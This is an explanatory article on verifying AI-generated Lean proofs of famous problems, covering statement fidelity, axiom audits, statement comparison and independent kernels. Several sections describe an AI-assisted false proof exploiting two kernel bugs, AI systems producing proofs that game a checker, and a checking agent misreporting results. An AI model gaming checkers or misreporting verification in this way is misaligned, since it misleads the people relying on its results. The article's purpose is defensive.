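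Whether a strange value does harm depends on the theorem. A whole number is *powerful* if, whenever a prime divides it, the square of that prime also divides it. For example, 72 = 2³ × 3² is powerful. Erdős, Mollin and Walsh conjectured that three consecutive whole numbers are never all powerful. The public Lean definition counts 0 and 1 as powerful, because the list of prime factors it uses is empty for both. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) explains that this does not affect the conjecture, since three consecutive numbers starting at 0 or 1 would include 2, which is not powerful. It would affect a theorem about pairs, because the first two consecutive powerful numbers should be 8 and 9 but are 0 and 1 under this definition.

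Errors can also start outside Lean. A problem may be ambiguous or trivial as written, before anyone formalises it, and a company may claim more than its theorem states.

### Reading Mathlib's Riemann Hypothesis

The Lean file behind Alpöge's announcement contains a theorem called `riemannHypothesis`, whose statement is the single word `RiemannHypothesis`. That word comes from Mathlib, and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes its definition. An equivalent version, with a comment after each line, looks like this:

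```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ,                           -- for every complex number s,
    riemannZeta s = 0 →              -- if zeta is zero at s,
    (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →   -- and s is not -2, -4, -6 and so on,
    s ≠ 1 →                          -- and s is not 1,
    s.re = 1 / 2                     -- then the real part of s is one half
```

Each arrow means "implies". Mathlib puts the three conditions in brackets instead of joining them with arrows, but the meaning is the same. The first condition restricts the claim to zeros of the zeta function.

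The next condition removes the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It requires that no natural number n satisfies s = −2(n + 1). Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so n + 1 runs through 1, 2, 3 and so on. Without this condition the statement would be false, because −2 is a zero and its real part is not one half. Writing −2n instead would also have removed s = 0, which would have been harmless because zeta equals −1/2 there.

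Zeta has a *pole* at 1, which means that its values grow without limit as s approaches 1, so on paper the condition `s ≠ 1` is unnecessary. In Lean, however, `riemannZeta 1` has to be some complex number. If that number were 0 and the condition were missing, s = 1 would be a zero with real part 1, and the formal hypothesis would be false for a reason unconnected with the primes. Mathlib's construction gives about −0.98, so the condition currently excludes nothing, but it means that readers don't need to know this value and that the definition will still be right if the maintainers change it.

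The definition does not mention the strip between real parts 0 and 1, where the interesting zeros lie, but it doesn't need to, because it already excludes all the zeros outside the strip.

All of this assumes that `riemannZeta` is the right function. Textbooks introduce zeta as the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which converges only when the real part of s is greater than 1. Elsewhere, mathematicians use the function's standard extension, and so does Mathlib. If someone had defined zeta in Mathlib by the sum alone, every point with real part 1 or less would count as a zero, because Mathlib assigns the value 0 to an infinite sum that doesn't converge. The same formal statement of the hypothesis would then be false, with s = 0 as a counterexample. Mathlib also contains proofs that `riemannZeta` agrees with the sum wherever the sum converges and that it has the known value π²/6 at s = 2.

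Alpöge's file proves four more theorems. One is the corresponding statement for all Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and help to count primes by their remainders. Sutherland notes that on his page "GRH", short for the generalised Riemann hypothesis, refers to the hypothesis for these functions only. Mathematicians also use the name for larger families of functions, so a reader could easily think the proof covers more than it does.

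### Problems that were unclear from the start

Many problems in the catalogues, unlike the Riemann Hypothesis, don't have a settled meaning. Erdős problem 728 is about how large the gap k = a + b − n can be if a! b! divides n! k!, where a! stands for 1 × 2 × … × a. With a = 4, b = 3 and n = 6, the gap is 1, and 4! × 3! = 144 divides 6! × 1! = 720.

As written, the question is trivial. If a = n, then k = b and both products are n! b!, so the first divides the second however large b is. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, notes that such easy examples exist and that one way to exclude them is to require a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n for some fixed ε > 0. This condition is a later reader's attempt to restore what the question must have been about.

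Kevin Barreto used GPT-5.2 Pro together with Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, to prove a version with such restrictions in Lean. For any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and 0 < ε < 1/2, there are infinitely many triples for which the divisibility holds, a and b both lie between εn and (1 − ε)n, and

C₁ log n < a + b − n < C₂ log n.

Since C₁ can be as large as you like, the gap can exceed any fixed multiple of log n.

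Sothanaphan describes 728 as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by an AI system on its own. Whether that is right depends on how the problem is read. The theorem answers it if Erdős and his co-authors wanted to know whether the gap can exceed every multiple of log n in the non-trivial cases, but only partly if they wanted to know how large the gap can get. Terence Tao observed that the argument also works for gaps up to exp(c√log n) for a small constant c, and these eventually exceed every multiple of log n. Read literally, the problem is trivial. The proof passes Lean's check whichever of the three readings was intended.

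A single word, such as "density", can leave a similar choice open. Of the numbers from 1 to 999, exactly a ninth (111) start with the digit 1. Of those from 1 to 1,999, more than half (1,111) do. The share keeps swinging between these levels and never settles, so the set of numbers starting with 1 has a positive "lower density" (the level to which the share keeps falling back) and a larger "upper density", but no density in the strict sense. A question about sets of positive density can have different answers under the three definitions. AlphaProof Nexus exposed this kind of weakness in the formal statements of two Erdős problems when its first proofs used an unintended meaning of density. Prose proofs can miss the intended question in the same way, as most of Aletheia's technically correct answers did.

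*OEIS Open* (2026) measures how many conjectures from the sequence catalogue language models can prove. It reports that some of its own conjectures are probably misformalised, though it can still be used to compare models. That seems reasonable, since every model is given the same faulty statements, but it doesn't help someone who wants to rely on a particular theorem. The h1 system proved two conjectures from *Written on the Wall II*, a list of computer-generated conjectures, only after their formal statements had been corrected. A report of such a result should describe the correction, because anyone who looks up the original conjecture will find a different statement.

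Sometimes a problem has several reasonable formal versions. For the FrontierMath Erdős test, Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of their 68 conjectures from Formal Conjectures, a public collection that Google DeepMind maintains. Where the collection had more than one version of a problem, Bloom picked the one he thought represented the problem best. The test also required statements that a system could prove or disprove, but the Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks for a number. It asks how many colours you need to colour every point of the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so Adamczewski and Bloom wrote three conjectures, one for each value. Proving any of them would solve the problem. A system could also settle one by disproving it, but that would still leave two possible answers.

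### The Lean code and the paper

In the November 2026 TechCrunch article *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Mehta remarks that the computer checks of OpenAI's October results "can slip", but gives no example. The best-documented slip from that autumn concerns an earlier result, the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI released in September as a paper with Lean code.

OpenAI described the code as a formalisation of the results in the paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) finds that the code and the paper differ. In Lemma 8.6, for example, the paper states a stronger estimate than the Lean code proves. The written proof could therefore be wrong even though Lean accepts the code. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the study, nevertheless thinks that the code contains a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s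 approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

Such a difference can arise innocently. An agent writing Lean has to prove the final theorem, and if a weaker lemma is enough, it doesn't need to prove the stronger one in the paper. This doesn't weaken the formal proof, but a mathematician who uses the estimate from Lemma 8.6 elsewhere is relying on something Lean never checked. Comparing only the final theorem with the original problem would not reveal this, so a reader who also wants to trust the paper has to compare its lemmas with the Lean versions one by one.

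### What the Navier–Stokes theorem covers

OpenAI and Quanta Magazine described the Navier–Stokes result as a solution to the Millennium problem. *The Millennium Prize Problems* (Carlson, Jaffe and Wiles) reproduces the official problem descriptions, so anyone can check the claim against them. In the Navier–Stokes description, Charles Fefferman asks for a proof of any one of four statements, to give solvers "reasonable leeway".

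| Statement | Where the fluid is | Outside force | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | A smooth solution exists for all time, whatever the smooth start |
| B | Space in which the flow repeats periodically | None | The same |
| C | All of three-dimensional space | Allowed | For some smooth start and smooth force, no such solution exists |
| D | Space in which the flow repeats periodically | Allowed | The same |

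OpenAI claimed C and D, for a fluid that starts at rest and then has a smooth force applied to it. Fefferman's text explicitly allows a force in both statements, so a singularity under a force can meet the official formulation. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treats this as an open question and reads OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign of doubt. C and D also limit the force. In C, the force and all its derivatives must fade faster than any power of distance and time, so a solver cannot simply push the fluid infinitely hard at one point.

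Fefferman's C requires that *no* smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time. A theorem that one particular solution becomes singular does not prove this by itself, because another solution with the same initial conditions and force might stay smooth. A standard argument rules this out, but the Lean proof has to include it. Although C is about any positive viscosity, a formal theorem for a viscosity of 1 would be enough. If you run a flow λ times as fast and adjust the force to match, a solution for viscosity ν becomes a solution for viscosity λν.

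Statements A and C could both be true, because A is about fluids with no external force, while C requires only one example of breakdown in a fluid with an external force. OpenAI's theorem therefore solves the problem as Fefferman set it but leaves open whether a fluid can break down without an external force. An accurate headline would be "Smooth fluid motion can break down under a smooth force".

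### The Yang–Mills claim

Physicists use the equations of Yang–Mills theory to describe electromagnetism and the strong and weak nuclear forces. In the official description of the problem, Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten ask for a proof that, for every symmetry group of a certain type, a non-trivial quantum version of the theory exists in four-dimensional space-time and has a *mass gap*, meaning that its lowest energy above that of empty space is higher by at least some fixed positive amount Δ.

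A formal statement of this problem is much harder to judge than one of the Riemann Hypothesis. The theory has to satisfy axioms at least as strong as those in two cited works, and at short distances it has to agree with predictions "as described in textbooks". Anyone who writes the problem in Lean must decide what those predictions are and how to express them.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced existence proofs for several theories of this kind. According to *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit's blog, the announcement dated the Yang–Mills proof to 9 September and its Lean version to 16 October. OpenAI did not publish the 1,147-page proof at first, but gave it to five physicists, David Gross, Jaffe, Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. On 10 November they said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental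 physics is trustworthy* reports that they had checked whether the Lean formalisation, about a million lines long, matched the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the prose proof.

The proof does not establish the mass gap, so it can't solve the whole problem. The disagreement is about whether it solves the existence part. Woit argues that it does not, because Jaffe and Witten exclude this kind of proof, "weak-existence (compactness)", in a footnote unless the solver proves more about the limit by other means, "such as the existence of a mass gap and the axioms".

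To construct a quantum theory, mathematicians can start with approximations, for example on a finite grid of points, and then make the grid finer and larger. Ideally, the approximations converge to one theory. A *compactness* argument shows only that some selection of them converges. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … does not converge, but its odd-numbered terms converge to 0 and its even-numbered terms to 1. The argument may reveal little about the limit, and another selection may have a different one. *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, an article on the news aggregator Head Topics, says that OpenAI's own paper notes that it proves neither a unique limit for infinite volume nor a mass gap.

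On the mathematics, the physicists answer that the existence part has been proved. Their verdict carries some weight because Jaffe wrote the official description with Witten and presumably knows what the footnote was for, though OpenAI chose the committee. Witten, who was not on the committee, called the proof a "very important milestone". In a later statement, the five also defended keeping the material private. A commenter under Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* quotes them as saying that they had not expected or solicited OpenAI's claim and thought they had a responsibility to check it before distributing it. This answers the complaint about secrecy but not the objection from the footnote.

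Whether OpenAI has solved the existence part depends on how one reads the footnote's exception. If a solver must establish both the mass gap and the axioms, a compactness proof cannot count until the mass gap is proved, and OpenAI has not solved this part. If these are only examples of suitable properties, proving the axioms for the limit might be enough. A reader would then check that the Lean theorem proves each required axiom for the limit and not just for the approximations. The first reading fits the words better because the footnote joins the two with "and", so it is safer to describe the result by the properties it proves than as half of a Millennium problem. The result could still be very important. Jaffe and Witten wrote that they knew of no non-trivial four-dimensional theory that satisfied the axioms, and that even a construction in a finite volume would be a major breakthrough.

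In its announcement, OpenAI also promised "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the theory that covers all the known elementary particles. After the physicists released the 1,147 pages, Woit objected that the model lacks two things the Standard Model needs: a Higgs field and an account of how its symmetries break. He also called the physicists' assessments of this part highly incomplete. His language is harsh (he calls the announcement fraudulent), but the objection is easy to check by looking for a Higgs field in the definitions. Lean cannot catch this kind of overstatement because the phrase is in the press release, not the code.

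### How to read a formal statement

Before opening the Lean file, it helps to read the problem in its original words and write down what a faithful version must contain. Otherwise it is easy to read the desired meaning into the formal statement. The rest of the check takes four steps.

1. **Unfold the definitions.** Replace each name in the theorem with its definition, and repeat until only familiar terms remain. For the Riemann Hypothesis, this means going beyond the definition above to the construction of `riemannZeta`. Authors can shorten the work by reusing definitions that others have already examined. The project on powerful numbers copied the public definition exactly and recorded which version it came from, because otherwise readers would have had to trust a translation between two definitions. A comparator can then confirm mechanically that the theorem proved is the one in a trusted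 file, so that people need to read only that file.

2. **Test special cases.** Try 0, 1, the empty set and the smallest and largest values that the hypotheses allow. For a sequence, compute the first few terms and compare them with the catalogue. Find at least one object that satisfies all the hypotheses, in case there are none. Agents are well suited to this step. Someone can ask several of them to prove or disprove the statement by the cheapest possible trick, before anyone spends money on a serious attempt. For problem 728, an agent would probably try a = n within minutes. A very short proof of a famous problem is a reason to repeat this step.

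3. **Prove known consequences.** If a definition is right, established facts about the object should follow from it, as ζ(2) = π²/6 does for zeta. Formal Conjectures contains hundreds of statements whose purpose is to test definitions in this way. The same method works for whole statements. The powerful-numbers project checked the conjecture only up to 10¹⁴, and it also proved in Lean that the full public conjecture implies its bounded theorems. This shows that they are special cases of the real conjecture. A wrong definition can still pass a few such tests, so it is best to choose facts that depend on the parts most likely to be wrong.

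4. **Have an expert in the field sign it off.** The expert needs to know what the problem is for, which is how someone notices that a = n cannot be what Erdős meant. Few people know both the subject and Lean well, so two people may have to do this together. They should write out in ordinary language what the theorem states, with its restrictions, and sign that text. Anyone can then compare it with the press release. For OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem, it would contain the words "under a smooth outside force". For its Yang–Mills theorem, it would mention the missing mass gap.

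Experts need to approve the formal statement of a famous problem only once, and every later attempt can use it. In a large collection of obscure problems, someone has to check each statement separately. Left to Solve reported 2,616 problems solved in its first few days. At ten minutes per statement, one person would need about 436 hours to check them all.

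## Checking the formal proof by machine

Once someone has approved the formal statement, the rest of the check is mostly running software. The hardest test of that software began on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, made with Claude. The release was an archive of Lean code with a four-page note. Within two days, volunteers had run nearly every machine check that exists for a Lean proof.

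### What Alpöge released

The note describes the mathematics only in fragments. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the argument derives from Stepanov's method, which proves a simpler relative of the hypothesis by limiting how many points certain curves can have. The method uses a polynomial with a repeated zero at each of those points. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each point is a zero repeated 10 times, there can be at most 10 points.

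Multiplicity has no obvious counterpart over the whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of imitating it with a chain of *theta lifts*, constructions that turn a highly symmetric function belonging to one group of symmetries into a function belonging to another. The chain's length grows in proportion to the square root of the length of the argument's sum over primes.

Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. He dated the discovery to late on 15 November, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that he admitted to a limited grasp of some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms. International Business Times reported that the announcement did not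 specify the version of Claude.

A prose version he drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish it. A referee reading 40 pages a day would need about 17 years to finish it. The Lean archive has 175,187 files, or *modules*, with about 17 million lines and no comments. Volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in it, roughly three times as many as Mathlib had in May. All of them lead up to five theorems: the Riemann Hypothesis and four about Dirichlet L-functions.

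Readers have had little help understanding the proof so far. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has posted a draft explaining the methods to other mathematicians, as *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), on the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk, reported on 22 November. Alpöge plans a proper write-up and expects people to simplify the argument greatly.

### Four questions about any Lean proof

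Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard had published a guide to checking such a release on his blog. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) sets out four questions:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Buzzard was thinking mainly of OpenAI's October release, in which about 290 theorems came with Lean code. For around 38 of them, or one in eight, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

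The first question was unusually easy to answer for the Riemann Hypothesis, since Mathlib already contained the statement and experts had examined it. Machines can answer the other three. How much testing they need depends on whether the code might exploit flaws in the checks. The Lean FRO manual distinguishes "honest" proofs, which may contain mistakes, from "malicious" ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. A proof can belong there even if the AI system that produced it had no intention to deceive. A model trained to produce whatever Lean accepts can succeed by exploiting a bug that lets a false proof through.

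### Compiling the files

Compiling a project means running Lean, including its kernel, on every file in order. A successful build rules out missing files, proofs that break off and steps that Lean can't verify. Reviewers also need to confirm that the build includes the file with the main theorem, as the Lean community guidelines point out, because Lean can't report errors in a file it never reads.

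Even this step is difficult with very large proofs. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, he put them in a *sandbox*, an isolated part of the computer, because unfamiliar code could in theory delete his files. His machine ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims until he had seen the code compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

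Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 of Alpöge's modules without an error, finishing at 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. He used version 4.33.1 of both Lean and Mathlib. He also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files and 378 other library files with the official copies, and they matched byte for byte. This rules out an altered library in which familiar names mean something else.

The Lean version matters because code that compiles under one release may not compile under a later one. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports on a website, written by an AI model, that used Buzzard's questions to check its own 26 Lean files. Two of them no longer compiled under the newest release, although nobody had changed them, and only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions specified which version to use.

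A successful build doesn't by itself show that a proof is correct. Lean accepts a file that contains `sorry`, with only a warning, and an author can switch off part of the checking. In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits found a more surprising weakness. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a very short false proof with the blue marks that Lean's editor puts beside a checked theorem. The fault lay outside the kernel, but it affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used, so his successful build alone could not have shown that his proof was correct.

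### The axiom audit

An *axiom audit* lists everything that a proof takes for granted. Without one, it would be easy to cheat:

```
import Mathlib

axiom shortcut : RiemannHypothesis

theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := shortcut

#print axioms riemannHypothesis
```

This file compiles, and its theorem has the same name and statement as Alpöge's. But the last line makes Lean print the axioms the theorem depends on, which would include `shortcut`. Only Lean's three standard axioms should appear: `propext` (equivalent statements are equal), `Classical.choice` (one may choose a member from any nonempty collection) and `Quot.sound` (objects that a construction has grouped together are equal).

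The Lean reference manual also explains which names should cause concern. `sorryAx` means that part of the proof is missing, perhaps in a lemma that the proof uses only indirectly. `Lean.trustCompiler` means that a step relied on the output of a compiled program, which the kernel did not check. Any other name belongs to an axiom that the author added.

Sutherland's audit found that all five of Alpöge's theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. The whole project contained 15 axioms, all from Lean's core.

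The audit has to check a particular theorem. A newer command, `lake check`, also prints a list of axioms, but that list covers everything in the exported file, including Lean's basic library. When Artificial Wasteland ran it on a theorem that uses no axioms, the command still printed the three standard ones. The list for a theorem can also change between versions. Eight of the site's theorems gained `Classical.choice` when a new Lean release changed the proof of a routine fact. The added axiom is harmless in ordinary mathematics, but it matters to anyone who has promised a proof without it.

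### Comparing the theorem with a trusted statement

An axiom audit does not show which theorem the code proves. A submission could, for example, define its own function called `riemannZeta` that equals 1 everywhere. That function has no zeros, so "all its zeros are on the critical line" is trivially true. The kernel would accept the proof, the audit would find nothing wrong, and the theorem might look the same as the real Riemann hypothesis.

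In May 2025, Jason Rute asked on the Lean community's chat forum for a tool to prevent this. He wanted it to test whether a theorem matches a reference statement and uses only certain axioms (Rute, 2025). He wrote that the tool could sometimes reject a good proof, but that wrongly accepting one should cause as much alarm as a bug in the kernel.

Comparator does this by comparing the author's code, called the *solution*, with a *challenge* file written by somebody else. The challenge states the theorem using only trusted definitions and has `sorry` in place of the proof. A short configuration file names the theorems to compare and the axioms to allow. Comparator then checks that the solution proves the same statement as the challenge, uses only the allowed axioms, and is accepted by the Lean kernel. Lean's description of the tool lists these as its guarantees. The comparison has to include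 the definitions the statement depends on, which is how it would catch the false `riemannZeta`.

In Alpöge's case, the Lean community wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. The exported challenge has 51,692 declarations (definitions, theorems and axioms), nearly all from Lean and Mathlib, while the full proof has 1,468,418. By the evening of 20 November, the proof had passed Comparator's comparison and axiom check, but the kernel had not finished checking it. A separate program, con-leche, had also compared the two files and confirmed all five theorems.

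*What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, a self-published experiment by Sonny, shows on a small scale why no single check is enough. It uses seven tiny files that all compile. One validly proves that 2 + 2 = 4, five seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one seems to prove that 1 is prime. The axiom audit exposes two of the six false proofs. A third skips the kernel, and only a fresh run through the kernel rejects it. The other three change the meaning of a definition and pass every automatic test, including a check by a separate kernel. A reader can catch these three by reading the definitions, and Comparator could catch them if someone had written a challenge file.

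### Replaying and exporting the proof

A *replay* reads the compiled files after compilation and passes every declaration to Lean's kernel again. The kernel already checks proofs during compilation, but Lean is also a programming language, and a file can contain programs that run while Lean compiles it. The kernel is then part of the same running program, so hostile code could interfere with it or add a theorem to Lean's records without a kernel check. Sutherland's replay of the 175,187 modules finished at about 18:17 UTC, with no rejections.

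Exporting the proof further separates the check from the author's code. An export program writes every declaration to a file in a simple format. For Alpöge's proof, this file is 61.6 gigabytes. It contains only data, without helper programs or other executable code, so hostile code from the original project cannot run during the check. The file can still contain a false proof, but a checker would accept it only because of a bug.

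An inert file also lets people use checkers that share no code with Lean. Chris Bailey wrote *nanoda* in Rust, and Mario Carneiro wrote *lean4lean* in Lean itself. *Con-leche* and its Rust version *con-ron* are newer and come with a proof of their own correctness.

Sutherland's page gave these results for the full proof at 22:05 UTC on 20 November:

| Check | Result | Time or reason |
|---|---|---|
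| nanoda, on the export | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, current version, on the export | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, on the compiled modules | Passed | Five modules needed a higher step limit |
| con-leche and con-ron, versions bundled with Lean 4.36.0 | Declined | No support for one kind of definition in the proof |
| lean4lean, version bundled with Lean 4.36.0 | Not applicable | Cannot read files from Lean 4.33 |
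| Lean's own kernel, on the export, in normal and "paranoid" mode | Running | No result yet |
| Comparator, from start to finish | Running | Kernel stage not finished |

A *thread* is one stream of work on a processor, so nanoda used up to 37 hours of processor time in its 28-minute run. Lean's own kernel can use only one thread, so a run of several hours without a result was not suspicious.

The timeouts and refusals are also less worrying than they may sound. Lean4lean stops after a set number of steps so that it can't run forever. Five modules contain long calculations that reached this limit, and lean4lean accepted all five when Sutherland raised the limit. "Declined" means the program reached a feature it doesn't support and gave no result. A judge should count this as neither a pass nor a rejection. The current con-leche supports the feature.

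### The statement of 21 November

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They answered all four of Buzzard's questions in the proof's favour and expressed "full confidence" in it. They also reported that dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export. Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement.

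The statement listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, which seems to go slightly beyond what had been publicly reported. According to Maier, that kernel's run on the export still had no result on the morning of 22 November, and neither did the kernel stage of Comparator, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for. The communities may have meant the replay of the compiled modules, or someone else's run may have finished sooner. Either way, the discrepancy was small, because the official kernel had already accepted every module and other kernels had accepted the export. Maier also reported that con-ron had now accepted the proof.

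By then volunteers had also derived a known consequence. Robin's inequality concerns σ(n), the sum of all the divisors of n, so that σ(6) = 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12. The inequality is

σ(n) < e^γ n log log n for every n > 5040,

where γ is a constant of about 0.577. It is true exactly if the Riemann Hypothesis is true, and an earlier Lean project had formalised this connection. Volunteers joined that project to Alpöge's proof, and the combined proof of Robin's inequality passed Comparator from start to finish. Any such proof has to contain a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, so this result partly made up for the unfinished run on the main theorem.

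All this happened remarkably quickly by earlier standards. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* describes the case of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson gave a proof in 1998, but after four years of review, a panel of twelve referees was only "99%" sure of it. Hales then started a project to check it by computer, which took from 2003 to 2014. Most of that work was writing the formal proof. Alpöge's proof was already formal, so only the computer check, which is quick, remained.

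### When the checker is wrong

A *soundness bug* is a mistake that makes a checker accept a false theorem. Once a checker accepts a single contradiction, an author can use it to prove anything. Lean's developers fixed several such bugs in the summer of 2026.

Patrick Hulin, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, found a flaw that hostile code could use to cheat, according to the release notes for Lean 4.32.1 of 22 July (Lean, 2026). The code had to be running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to cheat. Anyone who used Comparator was safe.

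The next one was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that was made with AI assistance and contained no `sorry`. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers posted a fix within an hour. The fault was in the program, not in Lean's logic. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces it to a missing check, which left part of a certain kind of nested definition unexamined by the kernel.

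Comparator didn't help here, as Lean (2026) acknowledged in the notes for version 4.32.2, because the false proof survived the export. More worryingly, the proof passed a week-old version of nanoda. Nanoda made the check that the official kernel had missed, but it had an unrelated bug, and the false proof used both bugs. Another developer had reported the nanoda bug shortly before, and nanoda's author had already fixed it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

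This case weakens the usual argument for using several kernels. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* makes that argument on the grounds that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. That is true of accidental errors, but an AI system that searches for anything two checkers will accept may find a separate weakness in each. De Moura advises keeping every checker up to date.

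The way people caught this bug should also make a judge cautious. Most mathematicians expect the Collatz conjecture to be true, so a disproof was bound to arouse suspicion. A false proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would not look absurd, because they expect that to be true too.

Some of the details are reassuring for Alpöge's proof. Lean 4.33.1 already contained the fixes for both July bugs and other kernel repairs from version 4.33.0. According to Lean's notes for 4.33.0, some of the older bugs also affected Comparator unless people used an external checker as well. Current versions of several external checkers accepted Alpöge's proof. An exploit would not normally need 819,000 lemmas, although one could be hidden among them.

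Some of the code, however, uses shortcuts that skip the checks Lean usually makes before a proof reaches the kernel. This is legitimate, but it leaves the kernels as the only protection for that code. The earlier checks would have stopped the Collatz trick, and only code that bypassed them could reach the July bug.

The checkers are also not all independent. The part of lean4lean that handles new kinds of definition is a translation of Lean's official kernel, and it had the same July bug. Con-ron is a translation of con-leche. So the five programs that accepted Alpöge's proof (the official kernel, lean4lean, nanoda, con-leche and con-ron) represent about three separate attempts to write a Lean checker, which is still much better than one.

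### Proving that a checker is correct

Since a checker is a program, people can state precisely what it should do and prove that it does. For example, a tiny checker for equations might have only two rules. It accepts any equation of the form a = a, and if it has accepted a = b and b = c, it also accepts a = c. Equations of the form a = a are true, and the second rule gives a true equation whenever it starts from true ones. The checker therefore never accepts a false equation, however long the proof.

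A proof for a Lean checker can follow the same plan, though with many more rules. The usual method interprets every Lean statement as a set, which has one member if the statement is true and no members if it is false. The author then shows, rule by rule, that whenever the checker accepts a proof of a statement, the proof corresponds to a member of that statement's set. The checker therefore can't accept a proof of a false statement, because its set has no members. Con-leche and con-ron come with a formal proof of this kind of guarantee. The Lean and Mathlib communities describe the guarantee as holding "relative to set theory", the theory in which mathematicians usually ground their subject.

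The guarantee has to rest on an assumption from outside Lean. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. If Lean could prove, without further assumptions, that a full checker for Lean never accepts a contradiction, it would have proved its own consistency. Logicians have shown that Lean is consistent if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent together with the assumption that certain very large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals, exist. Many logicians regard this assumption as mild, but it goes beyond the standard axioms.

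Proving a checker correct and then having another checker confirm that proof is somewhat circular. A bug in the confirming program could hide an error in the proof about con-leche, but only if the bug affected that particular proof. The people who wrote the proof wanted a working checker, so they had no reason to exploit a bug, and other kernels can check the same proof. This leaves much less room for error than a bug that a false proof of the Riemann Hypothesis could exploit directly. If Lean's logic were inconsistent, though, more confirmations would not help, because all the checkers implement that logic.

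The July bug suggests that such proofs are worth the effort. Carneiro has been working on a correctness proof for lean4lean, but it did not yet cover the kind of definition in which the bug occurred. De Moura thinks that finishing this part would have exposed the bug. Correctness proofs still have limits, because they apply to a program as written and the computer runs a compiler's translation of it.

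### Checks run by an AI agent

Sutherland discloses that he ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the company whose model helped find the proof also supplied the agent that tested it. Anthropic also had a good deal at stake, because its shares had started trading the day before the announcement. Even by mistake, an agent could report a pass that never happened, check the wrong file or choose settings that hide a problem.

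The main answer is that other people can repeat the work and compare the files. Sutherland published a *hash* of the export, a string of 64 characters that a standard formula computes from the whole file. Changing a single character in the 61.6 gigabytes gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same one. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code on their own machines and got the same export. Someone also repeated the build in a sandbox without network access and got the same result. So Claude Code can't have altered the proof between Alpöge's archive and the export.

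But a matching export doesn't show that any checker accepted it, so other people have to run the checkers too. The communities' statement mentions several third-party checkers but refers readers to Sutherland's page for the details, so the published evidence for this step depends more on him. The step is easy to repeat. He gives the commands, and con-leche takes less than four minutes with about 50 gigabytes of memory and 64 threads. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything fishy was "approximately zero", which seems fair given how easily others could expose a false report.

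### What is still left to trust

When every check has passed, nobody needs to trust Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic. But some assumptions remain:

- The definitions in the trusted statement mean what mathematicians mean by them.
- Lean's logic is consistent, which follows from the assumptions about set theory.
- At least one of the checkers was right about this particular file. It doesn't matter which.
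- The tools that exported the proof and compared the statements did so correctly. Two separate tools made the comparison, but both depend on a correct export of the challenge.
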